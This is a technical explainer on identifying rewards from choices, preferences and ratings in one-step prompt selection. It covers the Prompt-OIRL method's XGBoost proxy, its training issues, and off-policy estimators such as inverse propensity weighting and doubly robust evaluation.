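$$R(s, a) = \lambda \log q(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

Here $q$ is the expert's policy, $\lambda$ measures how random the expert's choices are, and $v$ can be any function of the state. Each $v$ gives a different reward but the same behaviour, because the reward has more unknowns than behaviour can determine. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. This leaves one unknown per state, which is the expert's expected future reward from that state, including a bonus for randomness. We therefore can't separate the expert's immediate reward from its expected future reward using behaviour alone.

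Cao and colleagues also found that we can usually determine the reward up to a single constant by observing experts who share that reward but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments.

### The one-step case

When the task is to choose a prompt, nothing follows the choice, so we can set $\gamma = 0$ and the last term disappears. Write $r(x, \pi)$ for the reward of using prompt $\pi$ on query $x$, which for arithmetic is the probability of a correct answer. Then

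$$r(x, \pi) = \lambda \log q(\pi \mid x) + v(x)$$

Since $v(x)$ can be anything, we can add any function of the query alone to the reward without changing the expert's choices. This is the constant left open in the earlier example with three prompts, except that each query now has its own.

Adding the same number to every prompt's reward doesn't affect an expert who always picks the best prompt either, because the same prompt still has the highest reward.

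Suppose that on an easy query the model succeeds 95% of the time with prompt A and 85% with prompt B, and on a hard query 25% with A and 15% with B. The gap is ten points on both queries, so an expert with the same $\lambda$ on both chooses A equally often on each. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell which query is hard. That doesn't matter for choosing a prompt, but it does matter for deciding which likely failures to pass to a person or a stronger model.

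Cao and colleagues' remedy doesn't help here, because a different discount factor or environment changes nothing when there are no later steps. A rating does help, because if we know $\lambda$ and the success rate of one prompt on the query, we can calculate $v(x)$ and then use the choice probabilities to find the success rates of all the other prompts.

If we don't know $\lambda$, we know the differences in reward between prompts only up to a common factor. Consider the expert who picked A, B and C in proportions of 60, 30 and 10. If $\lambda = 1$, the rewards for A and C differ by 1.79, so they can't be success probabilities, which differ by at most 1. If the expert does care about success probability alone, $\lambda$ is at most 0.56, but it could be any smaller positive value.

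### When the model of the expert is wrong

All of this assumes that we know how the expert turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate asked what happens if we don't. They found that if we model the expert as always acting optimally, any error in that model can lead us to infer the wrong reward. With the noisy model, which they call *Boltzmann-rational*, we can still identify the best action as long as the real expert takes it more often than any other. But we are only sure to rank all policies correctly if the model is wrong about nothing except the value of $\lambda$.

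The difference matters for prompts, as an example with two equally common queries shows. On the first, prompt A's success probability is 0.1 higher than prompt B's, and the expert knows this type of query well ($\lambda = 0.05$), so picks A 88% of the time. On the second, B's is 0.3 higher, but the expert is careless ($\lambda = 0.5$) and picks B only 65% of the time. A program that assumes the same $\lambda$ for both queries will infer that the first gap is over three times as large as the second, when it is actually a third as large. The program will still pick the better prompt for each query, but if it has to recommend a single prompt for both, it will choose A, although B's success probability is 0.1 higher on average.

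Freedman, Shah and Dragan, whose 2020 work Skalse and Abate cite, showed that being wrong about which options the expert had can be catastrophic in some cases. This mistake could easily happen with prompts. An expert who never uses C may never have heard of it, and a program that assumes the expert knew about C will conclude that C is bad. Learning the model of the expert from the same data doesn't solve the problem, because an expert who wants right answers and chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants wrong answers and reliably chooses badly. We prefer the first explanation because of what we already believe about experts.

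*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that the damage would be slight. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor, for some rewards the inferred reward is at least 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities. These are worst cases, and restricting the possible rewards might exclude them. Choosing a prompt involves neither discounting nor transitions, so neither problem arises there.

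Another of their results does carry over. If choice probabilities change smoothly with the reward, two almost identical patterns of choice can come from almost opposite rewards. If A is better than B by 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 1, the expert picks A 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if B is better by the same amount. It would take about 150,000 choices for a 95% confidence interval around 50.25% to exclude an even split. The distance measure ignores the size of the rewards, so it treats the two cases as complete opposites. The difference matters much less for choosing prompts, because picking the wrong one lowers the reward by only 0.01.

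### Learning when every demonstrator is flawed

Often the demonstrations come from several people, none of whom is good at everything. Maximum-entropy IRL copes badly with this because it tends to give high rewards to whatever is common in the data, including common mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a model of the expert's randomness. Instead they require a number $\epsilon_k$ for each demonstrator $k$, an upper limit on how far that person's average reward falls short of the best possible. A reward is *feasible* if it keeps every demonstrator within their limit. In the one-step case, with $q_k$ for the choices of demonstrator $k$, this means

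$$\mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\pi} r(x, \pi) - \sum_{\pi} q_k(\pi \mid x)\, r(x, \pi) \right] \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of feasible rewards can shrink but never grow. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 so that the limits don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

For the expert with the 60-30-10 choices and a limit of 0.1, equal rewards of one third each are feasible, since nobody can fall short when all prompts are equally good. Rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 are also feasible, so C, the expert's least common choice, may be the best prompt. The limit only requires that the expert's choices be, on average, nearly as good as the best prompt. To choose among the feasible rewards, Kim and colleagues take the one under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline, such as choosing at random,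 by the widest margin. For our expert this gives 0.57, 0.43 and 0, a sensible ordering that comes from the added assumption that the expert is better than chance.

Their theorems assume that the limits are correct, in the sense that no $\epsilon_k$ rules out a reward they are trying to recover. Let $d_k$ list how often demonstrator $k$ visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted, and let $d^*$ be the same list for the best policy. Then, under any feasible reward, the best policy falls short of optimal by at most

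$$\min_{w} \left( \Big\lVert \sum_k w_k d_k - d^* \Big\rVert_1 + \sum_k w_k \epsilon_k \right)$$

where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy, and their limits are small, every feasible reward is nearly right about that policy. This isn't very surprising, since the data then nearly contain the answer.

Another theorem applies even when no demonstrator is close to the best policy, provided the demonstrators are varied enough that each badly wrong reward would put at least one of them over their limit. The relevant limits must be nearly exact as well as correct, because a loose limit rules out few rewards. In practice, people rarely know the limits that precisely. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data, which is reasonable, but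 the theorems don't cover it.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the true best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

The other test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require a chain of calculator commands. Each of five demonstrators used one command correctly and got the other four wrong. Kim and colleagues measured how often the learned function scored a correct solution above a nearly correct one. With their method, the rate was 64% with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get, so it had apparently learned the mistakes. The set-up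 suits the new method, though, because four of the five demonstrators get any given command wrong. I don't expect ordinary annotators to be wrong so systematically.

### Choices, preferences and ratings compared

Rated prompts avoid much of this trouble because the ratings identify failures. But ratings take more effort to collect than choices, and some options fall between the two.

A *pairwise preference* records which of two prompts a person thinks is better. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, is

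$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, A) - r(x, B))}}$$

This is the noisy expert with two prompts to choose from and $\lambda = 1$, so it leaves the same ambiguity in the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, in reward models for language model answers, raising the scores of all answers to one query by the same amount changes no comparison. If people do choose this way, the standard fitting method recovers the reward differences, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. The comparisons must also link the prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition that a chain of wins must lead from any item to any other. If people compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, we learn nothing about how A compares with C.

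We could learn more about the reward from comparisons across queries, by asking people whether the model is more likely to solve one problem with prompt A or a different problem with prompt B. A theorem of Skalse and colleagues, applied to a single step, implies that such comparisons leave only one unknown constant for the whole dataset, instead of one per query. They also found that noisy judges are more informative than perfect ones. If people always pick the better prompt, we learn only the order, whereas a split of 55 to 45 or 95 to 5 also shows how much better one prompt is. We can infer the size of this gap only if the noise has the form the model assumes.

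For ratings, the closest result in Skalse and colleagues concerns exact scores, which in the one-step case fully determine the reward on the rated pairs. A single automatic check is much less informative, because it gives 1 or 0 for one answer, while the quantity we want is the probability of a correct answer. A prompt that works only 5% of the time can still get a 1. Even after a hundred trials, the estimate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. More trials reduce this error, whereas more choice data can't determine the unknown constant in the reward. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) compares ratings and preferences in one-step problems, where the best policy is the same for both but the reward is estimated differently.

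Some of the ambiguity returns when raters differ in how generous they are. Suppose Ann rates only prompt A and gives it 8 out of 10, and Bob rates only prompt B and gives it 6. Prompt A may be better, or Ann may be more generous. If both rate both prompts, a fixed difference in generosity cancels out when we compare the prompts. The overall level of the reward is still unknown, because we could raise every reward by one point, assume every rater is one point harsher, and get the same ratings.

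Real differences in taste are harder to deal with. If 60% of raters give A a 7 and B a 6, and the other 40% give A a 2 and B a 9, B has the higher average, 7.2 against 5.0. But 60% of raters prefer A, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled preferences gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. The average rating reflects how strongly the minority prefers B, but only if a point means the same to everyone, which we can't check from the ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions, and says that these assumptions often fail in practice. One alternative is to fit a separate reward for each user, as *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does. That avoids mixing tastes, but each user's reward then has its own unknown level, and combining the rewards into one score requires another assumption about how to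 compare people.

The table gives the position with unlimited data on a fixed set of queries and prompts, if the model behind each row is right.

| Data | What it determines | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, expert always picks the best | Which prompt is at least as good as the rest on each query | Everything else |
| Choices, noisy expert with known $\lambda$ | Differences between prompts on the same query | One constant per query |
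| Pairwise preferences within each query | Differences between prompts on the same query | One constant per query |
| Pairwise preferences across queries too | All differences | One constant overall |
| Repeated automatic ratings of each pair | The success probability of each pair | Nothing |
| Ratings from people who differ only in generosity, with overlap | All differences | One constant overall |
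| Ratings from people with different tastes | Each person's own scores | How to combine them |

### Pairs that nobody rated

The table covers only queries and prompts that appear in the data. Suppose someone writes a seventh prompt, beyond the six in the GSM8K data. Two proxies could match every existing rating, yet one could predict that the new prompt always works and the other that it always fails. The same is true of a new query, or of any other type of data. Skalse and colleagues similarly observe that when a learned reward is moved to an environment with very different states, the result depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

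Predicting the reward of an unrated pair requires an assumption about how it relates to the rewards of rated pairs. A simple one is that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x, \pi) = w \cdot \phi(x, \pi)$. The ratings then determine the reward of a new pair if and only if its features are a weighted sum of the features of rated pairs. Say the model gets 50% of a set of questions right with no prompt, 60% with an instruction to work in steps, and 60% with an instruction to imagine a panel of experts. If each instruction adds a fixed amount, a prompt containing both should reach 70%. But the two instructions could interfere with each other, and we can't tell from these ratings whether they do. If the new prompt is in French and every rated prompt was in English, even the additive assumption gives no prediction, because the ratings contain no information about the weight on language.

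Choices and within-query preferences determine less of the reward. Any feature of the query alone, such as its length, cancels when we compare two prompts on the same query, so its weight stays unknown however many queries we collect. A proxy trained on these comparisons could learn that step-by-step prompts work better on long questions, but not that long questions are hard.

A neural network's predictions for unrated pairs also depend on assumptions that nobody has written down. The only way to check these assumptions is to test the network on queries and prompts that were not in its training data.

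## How is a proxy reward built from rated prompts?

Prompt-OIRL collects a rating for every query-prompt pair, converts each pair into a row of numbers, and trains a classifier to predict the rating from that row. Its assumptions about unrated pairs come from how it converts text into numbers and what kind of classifier it trains.

### The table of ratings

With $N$ queries and $K$ prompts, the offline dataset for a target model $\ell$ is

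$$\mathcal{D}^{\ell} = \left\{ \left( x^{(i)},\ \pi^{(k)},\ r^{(i,k)} \right) \right\}_{i \le N,\ k \le K}, \qquad r^{(i,k)} = r\left(y^{*(i)}, \ell(\pi^{(k)}(x^{(i)}))\right)$$

For example, the earlier query about a runner's speed would supply a row with a 1 for the step-by-step sentence and rows with a 0 for the APE instruction and the three experts. The training rows leave out the model's answer, so a wrong answer becomes a 0 whether it missed by one or by a thousand.

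Five of the six training prompts ask for worked steps, either from the model directly or from a panel of imaginary experts. The sixth, "The answer is:", asks for the result straight away. The ratings therefore contain much information about whether steps help on a given query, but none about politeness or language. Sun and colleagues count the bare query as one of the prompts when they describe the method, but their list of training prompts has "The answer is:" in its place. The training data therefore has no cases in which the bare query did best.

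GSM8K's 7,473 training questions give the 44,838 rows counted earlier. The study's other two arithmetic collections, SVAMP and MAWPS, have 15,000 and 6,000 training questions, or 90,000 and 36,000 rows with all six prompts. Each of the three target models needs its own ratings, so the full study uses about half a million answers. A proxy trained on LLaMA-2's rows predicts LLaMA-2's successes, so anyone who switches to another model has to collect the ratings again or assume that the two models fail on the same questions.

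### Turning text into numbers

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Sun and colleagues use an OpenAI embedding model that produces 1,536 numbers for any text. They embed the query and the prompt separately, so each row has 3,072 numbers and a rating. GSM8K therefore needs only 7,479 embeddings, for 7,473 queries and 6 prompts, instead of one for each of the 44,838 combinations. Their formula for the proxy takes the query and the complete prompted query, but the processed data contain the embedding of the prompt alone instead of the prompted query.

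It also means that the prompt's half of the row takes only six values in the training set. The classifier can use those 1,536 numbers to tell the six prompts apart, but it has only six examples from which to learn what the numbers mean. Some experiments train on a single prompt, so the prompt's numbers never vary. A model built from decision trees cannot use them in that case, and it should give every prompt the same score on a given query.

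The classifier must also be able to combine the two halves. Logistic regression, the simplest choice, gives each number a weight and adds everything up:

$$\Upsilon(x, \pi) = a \cdot e_x + b \cdot e_\pi + c$$

Here $e_x$ and $e_\pi$ are the embeddings of the query and the prompt, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are learned. The query's contribution is the same for all prompts, so it cancels when we compare them, and the prompt with the largest $b \cdot e_\pi$ ranks first for every query. Such a model could predict success quite well but couldn't select different prompts for different queries. The classifier needs *interactions*, which let a prompt's effect depend on the query.

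### The loss

The proxy $\Upsilon_\theta$ gives each row a score, which can be any number, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score into a probability of a correct answer. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest *cross-entropy*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i,k} \left[ r^{(i,k)} \log \sigma\left(\Upsilon_\theta^{(i,k)}\right) + \left(1 - r^{(i,k)}\right) \log\left(1 - \sigma\left(\Upsilon_\theta^{(i,k)}\right)\right) \right]$$

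Because the rating is 1 or 0, only one of the two terms counts in any row. If the proxy predicts 0.8, the loss is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ when the answer was right and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ when it was wrong. More confident mistakes produce larger losses, so a prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.61 when the answer was wrong. A prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 either way.

This loss rewards accurate probabilities. If the proxy can't distinguish between 100 rows, and 70 of them have right answers, predicting 0.7 for all of them gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for 0.8 and 0.76 for 0.9. The best prediction is the share of right answers, so a well-trained proxy can estimate a success rate even though every rating is 0 or 1.

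### Gradient-boosted trees

The classifier is XGBoost, a widely used program for *gradient boosting*. It builds many small decision trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single numbers in the row, such as whether the 212th number is above 0.03, and the results lead to a *leaf* that holds a correction to the score. For cross-entropy, the error for a row is the predicted probability minus the rating, so a prediction of 0.8 leaves an error of −0.2 after a right answer and +0.8 after a wrong one.

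Sun and colleagues publish three settings, which they use for every task and target model:

- `max_depth` is 10, so a tree asks at most ten questions before it reaches a leaf. This leaves plenty of room for interactions, since one path can contain questions about both the query and the prompt.
- `eta` is 0.001, which multiplies each tree's correction before XGBoost adds it to the score.
- `objective` is `binary:logistic`, the cross-entropy loss above.

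A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, or about 44 GSM8K rows per leaf if they spread evenly.

The paper does not give the number of trees, which matters a great deal at such a low `eta`. Say that 80% of the rows in a leaf have right answers, the prediction starts at 0.5, and later trees keep grouping these rows together. Each tree then closes about a thousandth of the remaining gap, so after $t$ trees the prediction is roughly

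$$p_t = 0.8 - 0.3 \times (1 - 0.001)^t$$

After ten trees, the default in XGBoost's basic training function, the prediction is 0.503. It rises to 0.69 after 1,000 trees and 0.80 after 5,000. In this simple case, the predictions would be in the same order at every stage, so even an undertrained proxy might pick good prompts. But 0.503 is a very bad estimate of an 80% success rate, so anyone using the score as a probability would need to know that training ran long enough.

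Training takes little compute. For GSM8K, it took 50 minutes on a MacBook Air or five minutes on 16 server cores.

### Why the neural networks collapsed

Sun and colleagues first tried fully connected neural networks as the proxy. They varied the number of layers and units, tried several kinds of dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting), and built a version that processed the query and the prompt in separate channels before combining them. All of these networks tended to predict 0 for every row or 1 for every row. With such a proxy, one can do no better than to use the best single prompt from the training data.

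Unbalanced ratings make this outcome more likely. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat solved 24.8% of the GSM8K test questions with its best prompt, so probably no more than about a quarter of its training ratings are 1. An untrained network that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of 0.69. If a quarter of the ratings are 1, the network can reduce its loss to 0.56 by outputting 0.25 for everything. It only has to adjust a single number to do this, and it needs no information about the query or the prompt. Its accuracy is then 75%, because an output of 0.25 counts as a prediction of 0. To improve further, the network has to find a weak pattern among 3,072 inputs, and it may stop learning before it finds one.

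The imbalance is reversed for strong models. On MAWPS, GPT-4 answered correctly 88% of the time on average with a single training prompt, so a proxy that always predicted success would look accurate but wouldn't help choose a prompt. For this reason, Sun and colleagues expect reward modelling to get harder as target models improve.

The paper does not give a cause for the collapse itself. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the trees learned from the same rows with the same loss, and GPT-3.5-turbo's average success rate on MAWPS was 66%, which is not extreme. The small scale of the inputs may have contributed. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so each of the 1,536 numbers is typically only about 0.026 in size, and a network can learn slowly from such small inputs unless they are rescaled. A decision tree only compares each number with a threshold, so the scale of the inputs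 doesn't affect it.

Neural networks can learn from prompt embeddings in a related problem. In *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained a fully connected network on pairwise preferences to score prompts, and the prompts it chose beat those chosen by a linear model in all their experiments. Their problem was easier because the network scored prompts for one task at a time and did not take the query into account. Still, the collapse in Prompt-OIRL looks more like a training problem than evidence that networks are unsuitable.

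Sun and colleagues suggest rebalancing the data for the hardest cases. If a quarter of the ratings are 1, we can count each of those rows three times. The best constant prediction is then 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, so the network gains nothing by ignoring the inputs. The price is that the outputs are no longer success rates. With weight $w$ on the right answers, a true rate $p$ appears as

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

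With $w = 3$, a prompt that works 10% of the time gets a score of 0.25, and one that works 25% of the time gets 0.5. The scores keep the prompts in the same order, and the formula can be inverted to recover the true rate. "All 0" is a misleading way to describe a failure because it ignores how the proxy orders the prompts. A proxy whose outputs range from 0.1 to 0.4 predicts 0 for every row by the usual cut-off, but it could still rank the prompts perfectly.

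### Is this inverse reinforcement learning?

Every row in the table already contains its reward, and the training is ordinary supervised prediction. Classical IRL starts from behaviour without rewards, so "offline inverse reinforcement learning" may not be the right name.

Sun and colleagues call their method offline IRL and defend the name at length in an appendix. They start by treating prompt optimisation as a reinforcement learning problem. Trial and error on the target model costs too much, so one has to learn from stored trials, which is offline reinforcement learning. This is usually difficult because there is no model of the *dynamics*, the rule for what state follows an action. But prompting takes only one step, so one can learn a reward from the stored trials alone and then choose the prompts that maximise it. Learning a reward and then optimising against it is the two-stage pattern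 of IRL, and the method is offline because neither stage needs new trials.

Sun and colleagues also compare their method with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard way of training chat models on people's judgements. In RLHF, a language model writes answers, people rank them, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then trains against the reward model. They regard this as IRL too, but an online form, because the language model can generate new text for the reward model to score. Prompt-OIRL has the same stages, but it fits prompts to what works on the target model rather than fitting a model to what people like. They also point out that, unlike in RLHF, the learned reward is useful on its own for evaluating prompts, no rater is available to judge new attempts, and the optimiser need not be a language model. It could be a human engineer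 who proposes wordings and checks their scores.

Sun and van der Schaar also use "IRL" in this broad sense in their 2025 review. They count RLHF as IRL because it infers underlying objectives from human feedback, and they describe Prompt-OIRL as "IRL-based". But they also define IRL more narrowly, as learning a reward whose maximisation reproduces the behaviour in the data. Prompt-OIRL doesn't meet that definition, because the behaviour in its data is trying all six prompts on every query, while maximising the proxy means using only one.

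Everything Prompt-OIRL learns about which prompts work comes from the ratings. Without them, the table would show only that every query appears once with each of the six prompts, and maximum-entropy IRL would score all six as equally good. Classical IRL doesn't need ratings because the expert's choices are informative. Here the experts wrote the prompts, which determines what goes into the table but not the rewards.

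What is unknown also differs. RLHF needs a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for what people like. For arithmetic the formula is known, since an answer either matches the key or doesn't, but we don't know in advance what the target model will answer. The proxy therefore predicts the target model's behaviour, while classical IRL infers someone's goals. Sun and colleagues remark that reward modelling might seem unnecessary here, and reply that computing the true reward requires a call to the model and a correct answer. That is a good reason to train a predictor, but it doesn't make the predictor inverse reinforcement learning.

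Other researchers use the terms differently. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that reward modelling and IRL share a high-level problem but differ so much in method and focus that people often treat them as separate fields. His book also describes *outcome reward models*, which estimate whether a written solution is correct. They train on right-or-wrong labels with the same cross-entropy loss as Prompt-OIRL, and the idea goes back to the paper that introduced GSM8K. The main difference is that Prompt-OIRL's proxy has to predict success before there is a solution to read. *QPO*, which also fits prompts to queries and learns from stored trials, calls its approach offline reinforcement learning. A statistician would probably call Prompt-OIRL's setting an *offline contextual bandit*, a one-step choice with a log of past rewards.

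The abstract of the version titled *Offline Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the data "expert evaluations", which is more accurate than "demonstrations".

The method is best described as supervised reward prediction, so the problems to look for are the usual ones in supervised learning, such as unbalanced labels, too few examples, and new inputs that differ from the training data. The ambiguity of classical IRL is mostly absent, because the ratings fix the success rates of the pairs in the table.

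### When people give the ratings

A person's rating can replace the automatic check in the same table, and the loss still works. If three out of five people accept an answer, the target can be 0.6 instead of 0 or 1. The lowest possible loss on that row is then 0.67, so a high loss may come from disagreement between people rather than a bad proxy.

The time needed for rating changes more than the mathematics. At one minute per answer, the 44,838 GSM8K ratings would take about 750 hours, and each new target model would require another 750 hours.

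Careless mistakes are fairly harmless if they are equally likely on every answer. If raters mislabel one answer in ten, a success rate of $p$ appears as $0.1 + 0.8p$, so rates of 90% and 60% become 82% and 58%. The better prompt still scores higher, but the gap shrinks by a fifth and the ratings vary more, so it takes nearly twice as many ratings to detect the gap.

Rating mistakes that depend on the prompt are worse. Suppose prompt A gives right answers 60% of the time and prompt B 55%, but B produces neat, numbered steps. If raters accept 10% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, then A's approval rate is 64% and B's is 68.5%. The proxy will learn to choose B, and more ratings of the same kind will reinforce that choice. Step-by-step prompts seem especially likely to cause this, as the tidy but wrong answer to the potted plants query showed.

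People also use scales differently, and a generous rater can make a prompt look better than it is. One alternative is to ask for comparisons instead of scores. Lin and colleagues argue that users can't reliably score an answer but can usually say which of two they prefer. *PrefPO* (2026) also treats comparisons as more reliable, citing earlier work on RLHF. Neither paper tests this claim for prompts.

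In the method of Lin and colleagues, a language model first writes a pool of candidate prompts from a few examples of the task. In each round, the user sees two answers, produced with two different prompts, and picks the better one. A network $h$ then learns a score for every prompt from all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry model. The next pair consists of the prompt $\pi_1$ with the highest score and a challenger:

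$$\pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi} \; h(\pi) + \nu \left\lVert \nabla h(\pi) - \nabla h(\pi_1) \right\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

The added term is a bonus for uncertainty. $\nabla h$ measures how the score changes with the network's parameters, and $V$ summarises the comparisons already made, so the bonus is large for prompts unlike those the user has already compared. The constant $\nu$ sets how much the search favours such prompts. The search makes good use of a small number of judgements, but it needs a user who keeps answering, while Prompt-OIRL works from a fixed record. The search also finds one prompt for the whole task.

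On 30 tasks, the method found better prompts than random search and two other selection methods. In every test, a program simulated the user by computing each prompt's accuracy and choosing between two prompts at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, a prompt that is ten points better wins only 52.5% of the time, so one comparison gives very little information. This made the simulated user harder to learn from than most real users would be. However, its errors had exactly the form that the network assumed, and neat layouts and changing preferences never affected its choices, which made learning much easier.

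Comparisons don't remove disagreement between people. Sun and van der Schaar review several remedies from work on chat models, including reward models with a separate setting for each user and training that maximises the reward of the worst-served group. Another method breaks people's choices down into independent directions in the embedding space. The main direction follows the majority's taste, and the others capture particular qualities. Sun and van der Schaar also report that plain classifiers, trained to label preferred answers 1 and rejected answers 0, can beat Bradley–Terry models when the annotations are noisy. This work all concerns ratings of answers and might not carry over to proxies that take only the query and the prompt as input.

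Everyday use produces ratings that nobody asked for, such as clicks. Kiyohara et al. (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, warn that simply fitting a model to logs of these ratings can give biased results. Someone chose which prompt to use for each query in a log, whereas a benchmark tests every prompt on every query. The table below gives an invented example.

| | Easy queries | Hard queries | Overall |
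|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A: approval | 85% | 40% | 80.5% |
| Prompt A: times used | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Prompt B: approval | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| Prompt B: times used | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prompt B is better on both kinds of query but looks far worse overall because people mostly used it on hard ones. A proxy can correct for this only if the query's embedding encodes how hard the query is. The standard alternative gives more weight to query-prompt combinations that are rare in the log, but with many possible prompts the weights become so uneven that the estimates are very noisy. Kiyohara et al. reduce this noise by pooling information across similar generated sentences, which adds a small bias, but they have tried this only on synthetic data.

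Some recent methods use a language model instead of people to compare prompts. *PrefPO* describes one from 2025, called PDO. In *PrefPO*'s own method, the language model also explains in words what to improve. This avoids the cost of human raters, but *PrefPO* trains no reward model, so it produces no learned score for rating a prompt on a new query.

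## How can a proxy evaluate prompts without running the model?

Scoring prompts with a trained proxy costs much less than running the model with each one. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Sun and colleagues estimate that using the proxy to choose among 110 prompts for one query costs about $0.0006, including the one call that produces the answer. Running the model with all 110 prompts and asking it to check its own answers would cost about $0.10.

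The proxy's predicted success rate has three uses, and a proxy can be good at one and bad at another. We can use it to predict success on a single query, for example to decide whether a person should check the answer. We can also use it to estimate how often a prompt works on average, so that we can pick a default, or to rank the prompts for one query, which query-dependent selection requires.

### Estimating average success

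Let $r(x, \pi)$ be the true probability of a correct answer and $\hat{r}(x, \pi) = \sigma(\Upsilon_\theta(x, \pi))$ the proxy's prediction. Let $g$ be a rule that assigns a prompt $g(x)$ to each query, such as "always use A" or "use the prompt with the highest prediction". The rule's average success is

$$V(g) = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ r(x, g(x)) \right]$$

Benchmark records usually contain a rating for every prompt on every query. To evaluate a rule for choosing prompts, we look up the rating of the prompt it chooses for each query and average these ratings. This doesn't require correcting for how people chose the prompts. We need a proxy only for queries without an answer key and for prompts that nobody has run.

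Each deployment record usually contains a query $x_i$, the one prompt $\pi_i$ that the system or user chose, and its rating $r_i$, so we never see how other prompts would have been rated. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares three ways to estimate $V(g)$ from $n$ such records.

The *direct method* averages the proxy's predictions for the prompts that the rule would choose:

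$$\hat{V}_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \hat{r}(x_i, g(x_i))$$

*Inverse propensity weighting* uses the actual ratings instead. It keeps only the records where the logged prompt matches the rule's choice, and divides each rating by $\hat{q}(\pi_i \mid x_i)$, the estimated probability that the logging system would choose that prompt for that query:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = \pi_i]}{\hat{q}(\pi_i \mid x_i)} \, r_i$$

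The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method and uses the matching records to correct the proxy's errors:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left[ \hat{r}(x_i, g(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = \pi_i]}{\hat{q}(\pi_i \mid x_i)} \left( r_i - \hat{r}(x_i, \pi_i) \right) \right]$$

We can try these on the invented log from the previous section, where prompt A looked far better than prompt B because people mostly used B on hard queries. People used A on 90 of the 100 easy queries, with 85% approval, and on 10 of the 100 hard ones, with 40% approval, so its overall approval was 80.5%. If they had used A on all 200 queries, its approval would have averaged 62.5%.

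A proxy that can't distinguish easy queries from hard ones would predict 80.5% for A on every query, so the direct method gives 80.5%. Weighting divides the easy ratings by 0.9 and the hard ones by 0.1, which gives $(90 \times 0.85 / 0.9 + 10 \times 0.40 / 0.1)/200$, or 62.5%. The doubly robust estimator starts with 80.5% and corrects the proxy's predictions, which were 4.5 points too low on easy queries and 40.5 points too high on hard ones. It also gives 62.5%. The same weighting gives 70% for B, so B is the better default.

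### When each estimate is biased

Let $\Delta$ be the proxy's error on the prompt that the rule chooses, $\hat{r} - r$. Let $\delta = 1 - q/\hat{q}$ measure the error in the estimated choice probability, where $q$ is the true one. If the proxy and the probabilities come from separate data, the biases are

$$\text{DM: } \mathbb{E}_x[\Delta] \qquad \text{IPW: } -\mathbb{E}_x[r\,\delta] \qquad \text{DR: } \mathbb{E}_x[\Delta\,\delta]$$

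The direct method is biased unless the proxy's errors average to zero over the prompts the rule chooses. Weighting is biased if the choice probabilities are wrong. The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the proxy or the probabilities are right.

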